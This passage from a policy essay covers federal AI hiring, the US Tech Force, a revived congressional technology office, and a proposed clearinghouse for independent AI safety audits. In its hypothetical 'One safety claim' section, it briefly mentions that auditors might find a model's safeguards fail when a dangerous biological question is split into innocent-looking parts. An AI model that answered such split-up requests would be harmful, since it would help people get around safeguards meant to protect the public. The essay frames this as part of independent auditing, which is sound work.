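The damage to particular AI projects is hard to judge because nobody appears to have published a count of the AI specialists who left. The drop in recruitment is clearer. Agencies posted 318 listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and March 2026. The cuts also weakened OPM, the office responsible for improving hiring. FAS and the Niskanen Center noted in 2025 that OPM had lost nearly all of the enterprise data analytics team it needed to track whether its reforms were working.

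### New rules, a bill and the Tech Force

The administration adopted much of the reformers' agenda while it was cutting staff. OPM's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 builds on the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, according to the government's *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025). Agencies may use applicants' self-ratings only to check minimum qualifications, and must test skills in some other way for every vacancy. They must also share more candidates with other agencies, and may set their own cut-off for which applicants to consider instead of considering only the top few.

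FAS and the Niskanen Center welcomed these changes but had two serious objections. The plan required nearly all applicants to write about the president's policies, which could serve as a loyalty test. It also required agency leaders, or someone they chose, to approve every advertisement and every selection. For the machine-learning vacancy, this would add delay and a risk that politics would outweigh the specialists' judgement. The plan also came with no new money.

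OPM has since said in *Trust, but Verify* that it ended the practice of letting applicants rate themselves. Yet in spring 2026 FAS still described the self-assessment questionnaire as the default. Both could be right if agencies have been slow to follow the new rules.

Members of both parties introduced the AI Talent Act in December 2025 to put similar reforms into law. It would create teams in agencies to recruit technical staff, and allow OPM to set up a central team to run pooled hiring. Experts could design and run the tests, which agencies could reuse through a shared online platform. The bill would phase out automated self-assessments over five years. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan* (2025) lists Encode AI, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Bipartisan Policy Center as endorsers.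 The bill contains much of what FAS recommends, but FAS does not appear to have endorsed it.

Congress has made little visible progress on the AI Talent Act. The House version was still in committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us' *AI Talent Act* (2025). In August, PolicyRisk's *A bill to establish Federal agency technology and artificial intelligence talent teams* listed the Senate version only as introduced. Both versions will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

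The administration's largest practical effort is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring 1,000 early-career technologists into agencies for two years. OPM handles applications and screening centrally. By May 2026 the programme had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at about 500, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said the programme was "going really well", and OPM insists that it will reach its goal.

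Recruiting five hundred engineers in less than a year is an achievement by federal standards, but the figures from May show that a central list can't make agencies onboard people quickly. The Department of Energy's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained about slow onboarding. Another official, Pete Waterman, wrote in a post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and was then temporarily placed on leave. FAS had warned in the spring that agencies were still making selections and offers separately, which it considers the main design flaw in pooled hiring.

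In July, OPM and the Pentagon also launched War Force, a drive to hire hundreds of engineers with skills in AI and related fields (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). The US Digital Corps, an older two-year fellowship, graduated its largest class that month, and Kupor told the graduates that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). In August, OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that early-career workers make up at least 33% of all outside hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

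The Biden administration also used multi-agency postings and technology recruiting programmes, according to Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*. Early-career engineers are better suited to building and maintaining the government's own systems than to challenging an AI company's safety evidence, which takes experience. The two-year terms also mean that knowledge is lost when people leave, as happens with FAS's fellows. A House bill from November 2026 would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*.

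### What other reformers would change

Most reformers agree with FAS about expert assessment and pooled hiring, but they disagree about what else is needed. Brown-Heidenreich and Zwetsloot would also cut hiring rules. They want OPM to audit its 318-page handbook for hiring examiners, because the executive branch imposed many of the procedures on itself, and they want Congress to demand quarterly progress reports. FAS puts more weight on the people who carry out reforms. It wants hiring teams in each agency to have their own budget, direct access to managers, and targets for actual hires.

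Experience so far supports FAS on this point. The Partnership for Public Service's *From the trenches* attributes the slow spread of skills-based hiring mainly to a lack of resources and the difficulty of changing large federal agencies, since the Chance to Compete Act already addressed the legal obstacles. If that is correct, the AI Talent Act will achieve little unless Congress also pays for the new teams.

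Neither approach would provide the legal mandate that the America First Policy Institute found to be missing. Even a 16-day selection process is too slow for the AI emergencies that the Center for a New American Security wants the government to be ready for.

Brookings pays more attention than FAS to what happens after someone is hired. It recommends career ladders that give technologists as much chance of promotion as other specialists, and posts that combine technical work with policy or oversight. FAS also mentions career paths, but its detailed proposals mostly concern hiring. Keeping AI specialists may be just as hard as hiring them, because a few years of government experience could make them more attractive to industry.

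### Adoption and contractors

Some evidence suggests that the government can adopt AI faster without hiring many more specialists. For its April 2026 study, Brookings examined the lists of AI uses that agencies published from 2023 to 2025, along with official memos and public comments. It also interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight agencies and collected federal job listings in seven occupations from January 2016 to March 2026. It used keywords to narrow the more than 165,000 listings to about 56,000 technical ones.

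Agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. But just under 3% of the technical job listings since 2016 explicitly mentioned AI skills, and the number of AI listings fell after 2024, while use was still growing. The count of AI uses is imperfect because agencies report inconsistently and the Department of Defense is exempt. The listings don't measure how many people were hired, and the 3% is probably too low because a keyword search misses AI jobs with vague descriptions.

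Contractors account for some of the difference. They were involved in 72% of the fully deployed AI systems for which agencies identified the developer. Purchasing also lets an agency use a company's experts without matching their salaries. Several of the obstacles that Brookings found would remain even if hiring worked perfectly. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the money arrives, and approval to collect feedback from the public can take six to nine months. Technologists without a supportive boss tend to use safer, conventional methods.

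Brookings nevertheless concludes that agencies need long-term in-house expertise, partly to supervise what they buy. More than 85% of the deployed systems that agencies classed as high-impact in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk management. Some of these gaps may be careless paperwork, but agencies are still putting AI into use faster than they are documenting its safety. An agency without specialists would struggle to tell whether a contractor's system worked as promised, or whether AI was needed at all.

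Contractors are an even weaker substitute when the government oversees AI companies, because the firms with the most expertise are often the ones being overseen. An independent contractor could still run useful tests on a model, but officials would have to decide whether to trust the results and what to require of the developer.

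## What public institutions does FAS want for AI, and would staffing them be enough?

An agency can recruit the right people and still waste their skills. FAS's Loren DeJonge Schulman told Correa in their August 2026 conversation that technologists used to join the federal government and wait three months for a working computer, and she suspects that some still do. She compared them to World Cup players having to play on concrete at an elementary school. In autumn 2026, FAS endorsed one new institution for AI and published a proposal for another. Both would need far more than working computers, and neither, as proposed, could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

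### What recruits need around them

DeJonge Schulman thinks a new public body needs legal authorities that fit its work, good administrative staff and some independence from politics. It also needs permission to fail, and its leaders should explain that need early to Congress and to the people who do the hiring.

She cites the US Digital Service (USDS), which helped agencies fix their technology, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates products such as mortgages and credit cards, as newer bodies that did reasonably well. She says they looked for powers that suited them instead of accepting the ones they started with. Finding these powers, which affected pay, hiring speed, procurement and enforcement, took inventive lawyers. Such bodies also revised bad procedures every few weeks instead of once a year.

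Her two examples had very different powers. The CFPB can take a bank to court, while USDS worked with other parts of government and had no authority over private companies. A team that helps agencies use AI could resemble USDS, but a body that oversees AI developers would need powers more like the CFPB's.

She also warns against relying on a celebrated new leader, because experiments tend to end when that person leaves. Someone who tests AI models for the government depends on colleagues who can buy computing time and get a contract signed. Even so, she regards talent as the final constraint on innovation, partly because temporary posts don't let people build the knowledge they need to change an institution.

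USDS itself illustrates the danger. *Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results* (Vinton, Savaiano and Sigelmann, 2026) draws lessons from a decade of government technology teams. It came from a project that FAS ran with Georgetown University's Beeck Center, in which more than 100 people took part. The paper describes talented teams that competed for money and staff, shared no strategy, and came to treat creating a team as a success in itself.

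The Federation of American Scientists' full guide, *What We Recommend for Building Better Digital Service Teams, Initiatives, and Results*, adds that these teams rarely had authority to hire, fire or hold anyone accountable for results. Most of their power came from the support of political leaders, who are eventually replaced. By June 2026, when the guide came out, USDS had become DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

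Vinton and colleagues recommend organising teams around a lasting service, such as renewing a passport, with annual funding and one person in charge. Their best American example is Direct File, the free online tax-filing service of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It had a single owner who could make daily decisions, and its customer support and product staff worked together. They admit that Direct File worked without changing the rest of the IRS. They also want a central digital department with real authority to stop agencies from launching poor services, as happens in Britain, though that authority would not extend to AI companies.

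The guide relies on practitioners' recollections, so it is better evidence of what frustrated them than of which structure would work. It is also mostly about the government's own use of technology.

### A technology office for Congress

In the 1960s, the congressional committees that oversaw federal research depended on expert witnesses from the agencies that would spend the money. Kate Kohn tells this history in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a Republican, wanted Congress to have its own advisers, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) opened in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. Committees could ask it to study a technology, and it explained the evidence and the pros and cons of different policies. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*,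 it did not tell Congress which policy to support.

OTA had a bad start. Erica Goldman, FAS's director of policy entrepreneurship, writes in its *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that by 1977 OTA's first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit and Congress had cut its budget. Board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stopped choosing staff and expert panels, and a new director, John Gibbons, kept OTA out of partisan fights. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. By 1988 the Associated Press was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

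Congress nevertheless stopped funding OTA in 1995. Goldman argues that this happened because too few members ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice affects decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to what the decision-maker needs at the time. In her view, OTA's advice was credible and legitimate but never salient. This helps explain why OTA had so few defenders, though more requests from members might not have saved it, since Congress had decided to make cuts.

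On 29 October 2026, four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor, Mark Takano, says that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future", as quoted in U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (2026). It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year.

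An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), shows how the sponsors hoped to create demand. It would have let any member of Congress request an assessment, and let staff give briefings or help draft legislation without waiting for the board's approval. The office would have tried to do an equal number of assessments for each party, and would have had to publish the findings of completed studies. The 2026 bill may differ in some details.

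Faster answers may be less trusted. Cash and colleagues found that most attempts to improve one of the three qualities weaken the others. A two-week answer is more useful to a member who is about to vote, but it leaves little time to bring together experts who disagree, which was one way OTA earned trust.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, Correa supported the bill, saying that AI was changing the assumptions behind policy "faster than policymakers can build their own expertise". The statement, one of his clearest on AI expertise in government, is more about the people who write laws than those who enforce them.

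Kohn quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, who said Congress must "dramatically increase" its basic knowledge to legislate meaningfully on AI. Fellowship programmes place some technologists in congressional offices, but AI companies' lobbyists are also offering members draft bills. She thinks members shouldn't have to rely on companies to describe their own products. FAS also gives technical help, though Kohn says its AI policy team is too small to meet current demand.

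Congress already has technology advisers at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, and at the Congressional Research Service. FAS says that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, while the research service has to answer quickly on every subject. In Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, Michael McCord, who had served on a panel that studied the question, similarly says that GAO looks backward by design. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in the 2019–20 Congress, one speaker called GAO "still far from filling the gap".

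That hearing is several years old, and FAS's statement does not assess GAO's technology work since then. Congress could give GAO more money to look ahead, which might bring results sooner than a new office would, since OTA took most of a decade to earn trust. FAS's better argument is Goldman's point that both parties would govern the new office, which might make members more willing to believe its findings.

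The bill's prospects are poor. Its sponsors introduced it with about two months left in the congressional calendar, earlier versions failed, and it specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million. Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025) recall that a House committee approved the same amount for fiscal year 2020, but the final spending law left it out. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) also contains a competing plan for a congressional science and technology adviser.

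### A clearinghouse for AI evaluations

The other proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), deals directly with the companies' evidence. In it, Nicholas P. Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers cannot simply certify their own products as safe. They write that AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests by the developer or by a firm the developer chose. That is an overstatement, since a few government institutes also test models, though those tests generally need the developer's cooperation.

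An outside auditor may not solve the problem if the company can pick a lenient one. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* cites a comment from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warning that companies may avoid hiring rigorous auditors. This gives auditors a reason to go easy on them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh would put a federal clearinghouse between AI developers and their auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign an auditor to each audit, so a developer could no longer reward a favourable audit with more work. AI companies that chose to take part would pay fees to support the system.

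They want private auditors to do the testing because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so an administration could try to help or punish a company by influencing which auditors the clearinghouse accredited or assigned.

Separating standard-setting from testing still has an advantage. Another memo from the Federation of American Scientists criticises a plan under which the National Security Agency would both set secret benchmarks for AI models and decide which models met them, with no outside expert able to correct its mistakes. With a clearinghouse, one body would set standards for auditors and others would examine the models.

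Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar idea, a common fund for assessors, who would need a track record of testing models for weaknesses and good security of their own. According to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's policy framework states that "self-assessment is not enough" and supports licensing and pooled funding for evaluators, so at least one leading developer might accept something like the clearinghouse. But companies with the weakest evidence have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

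Correa does not appear to have commented on the clearinghouse. His closest remark is in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), where he called rigorous scientific analysis of AI's effects essential for public trust.

### One safety claim

Suppose a company announces that its new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, and bases this claim on tests by its own staff.

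If the company had joined the clearinghouse, an auditor it had not chosen would examine the claim. The auditor could repeat the tests, look for ways around the safeguards, and check that the company had tested the same version it planned to sell. These checks would require access to the model and confidential records. The auditor might discover that the safeguards fail when a user splits a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones. The company could not then ask for a friendlier auditor, but it could still leave the scheme or release the model unless another law prevented it.

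The Congressional Office of Technology would help lawmakers evaluate the claim. A member might ask whether the company's results justified voting against compulsory testing. Within two weeks, the office could explain whom the company had counted as a novice, what the auditor had found, and which questions remained unanswered. In a longer study, it could compare compulsory audits with other options, such as making developers liable for harm.

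The office probably could not test the model itself, because its budget of about $6 million would have to cover every technology from AI to fusion. If the company had stayed out of the clearinghouse, the office would have little independent evidence. Neither Will's account of the bill nor the 2023 text includes any power for the office to delay a release.

### Independence, survival and legal power

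Both bodies would probably depend on people who had worked in the industry. Anthropic told NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, that the people skilled at attacking models to find their weaknesses worked at private AI companies. Some of these hires might share their former employers' view of which risks matter, or hope to return to those companies. An engineer on a year's leave from an AI company would have an even clearer conflict of interest.

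The clearinghouse would remove an auditor's need to please a client, but it could not change opinions formed over a career. OTA addressed this by putting people who disagreed on the same panel. The 2023 bill would also have let the board set rules for staff on leave, so the board could have barred them from working on their employer's products. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes another remedy, a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. The centre would develop ways to measure and evaluate AI models, which might also give auditors better methods.

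Governments can close expert bodies as well as ignore them. *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) recounts how the US government shut down 18F, which had helped build Direct File, in March 2025. Goldman's answer is to build trust and demand from the beginning. DeJonge Schulman says government should accept that a new body need not be permanent and will sometimes last only about three years, because momentum fades or the right leader is missing. A short life could suit an experiment in research funding, but auditing firms might not spend money on accreditation if they expected the clearinghouse to close. Industry fees would protect the clearinghouse from some budget cuts, but participating companies could then weaken it by leaving.

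The most serious objection is that expertise does not confer authority. An auditor may prove that a safety claim is false, and an adviser may explain the proof to every member of Congress, but neither creates a duty for the company to act. Kohn's argument partly answers this objection, because Congress can create that duty and needs expertise to do it well. She cites a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Members need technical advice to judge whether anyone could prove such a risk before the harm occurred. But members who understand the problem may still decide not to act.

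European rules show how legal backing can help outside evaluators get access to AI models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the code of practice under the EU's AI Act directs developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing. The Act does not explicitly require audits of how companies run their own evaluations. Congress could go further by requiring companies to pass an independent audit before releasing a model. The clearinghouse's auditors could then withhold approval from a company whose claim had failed.
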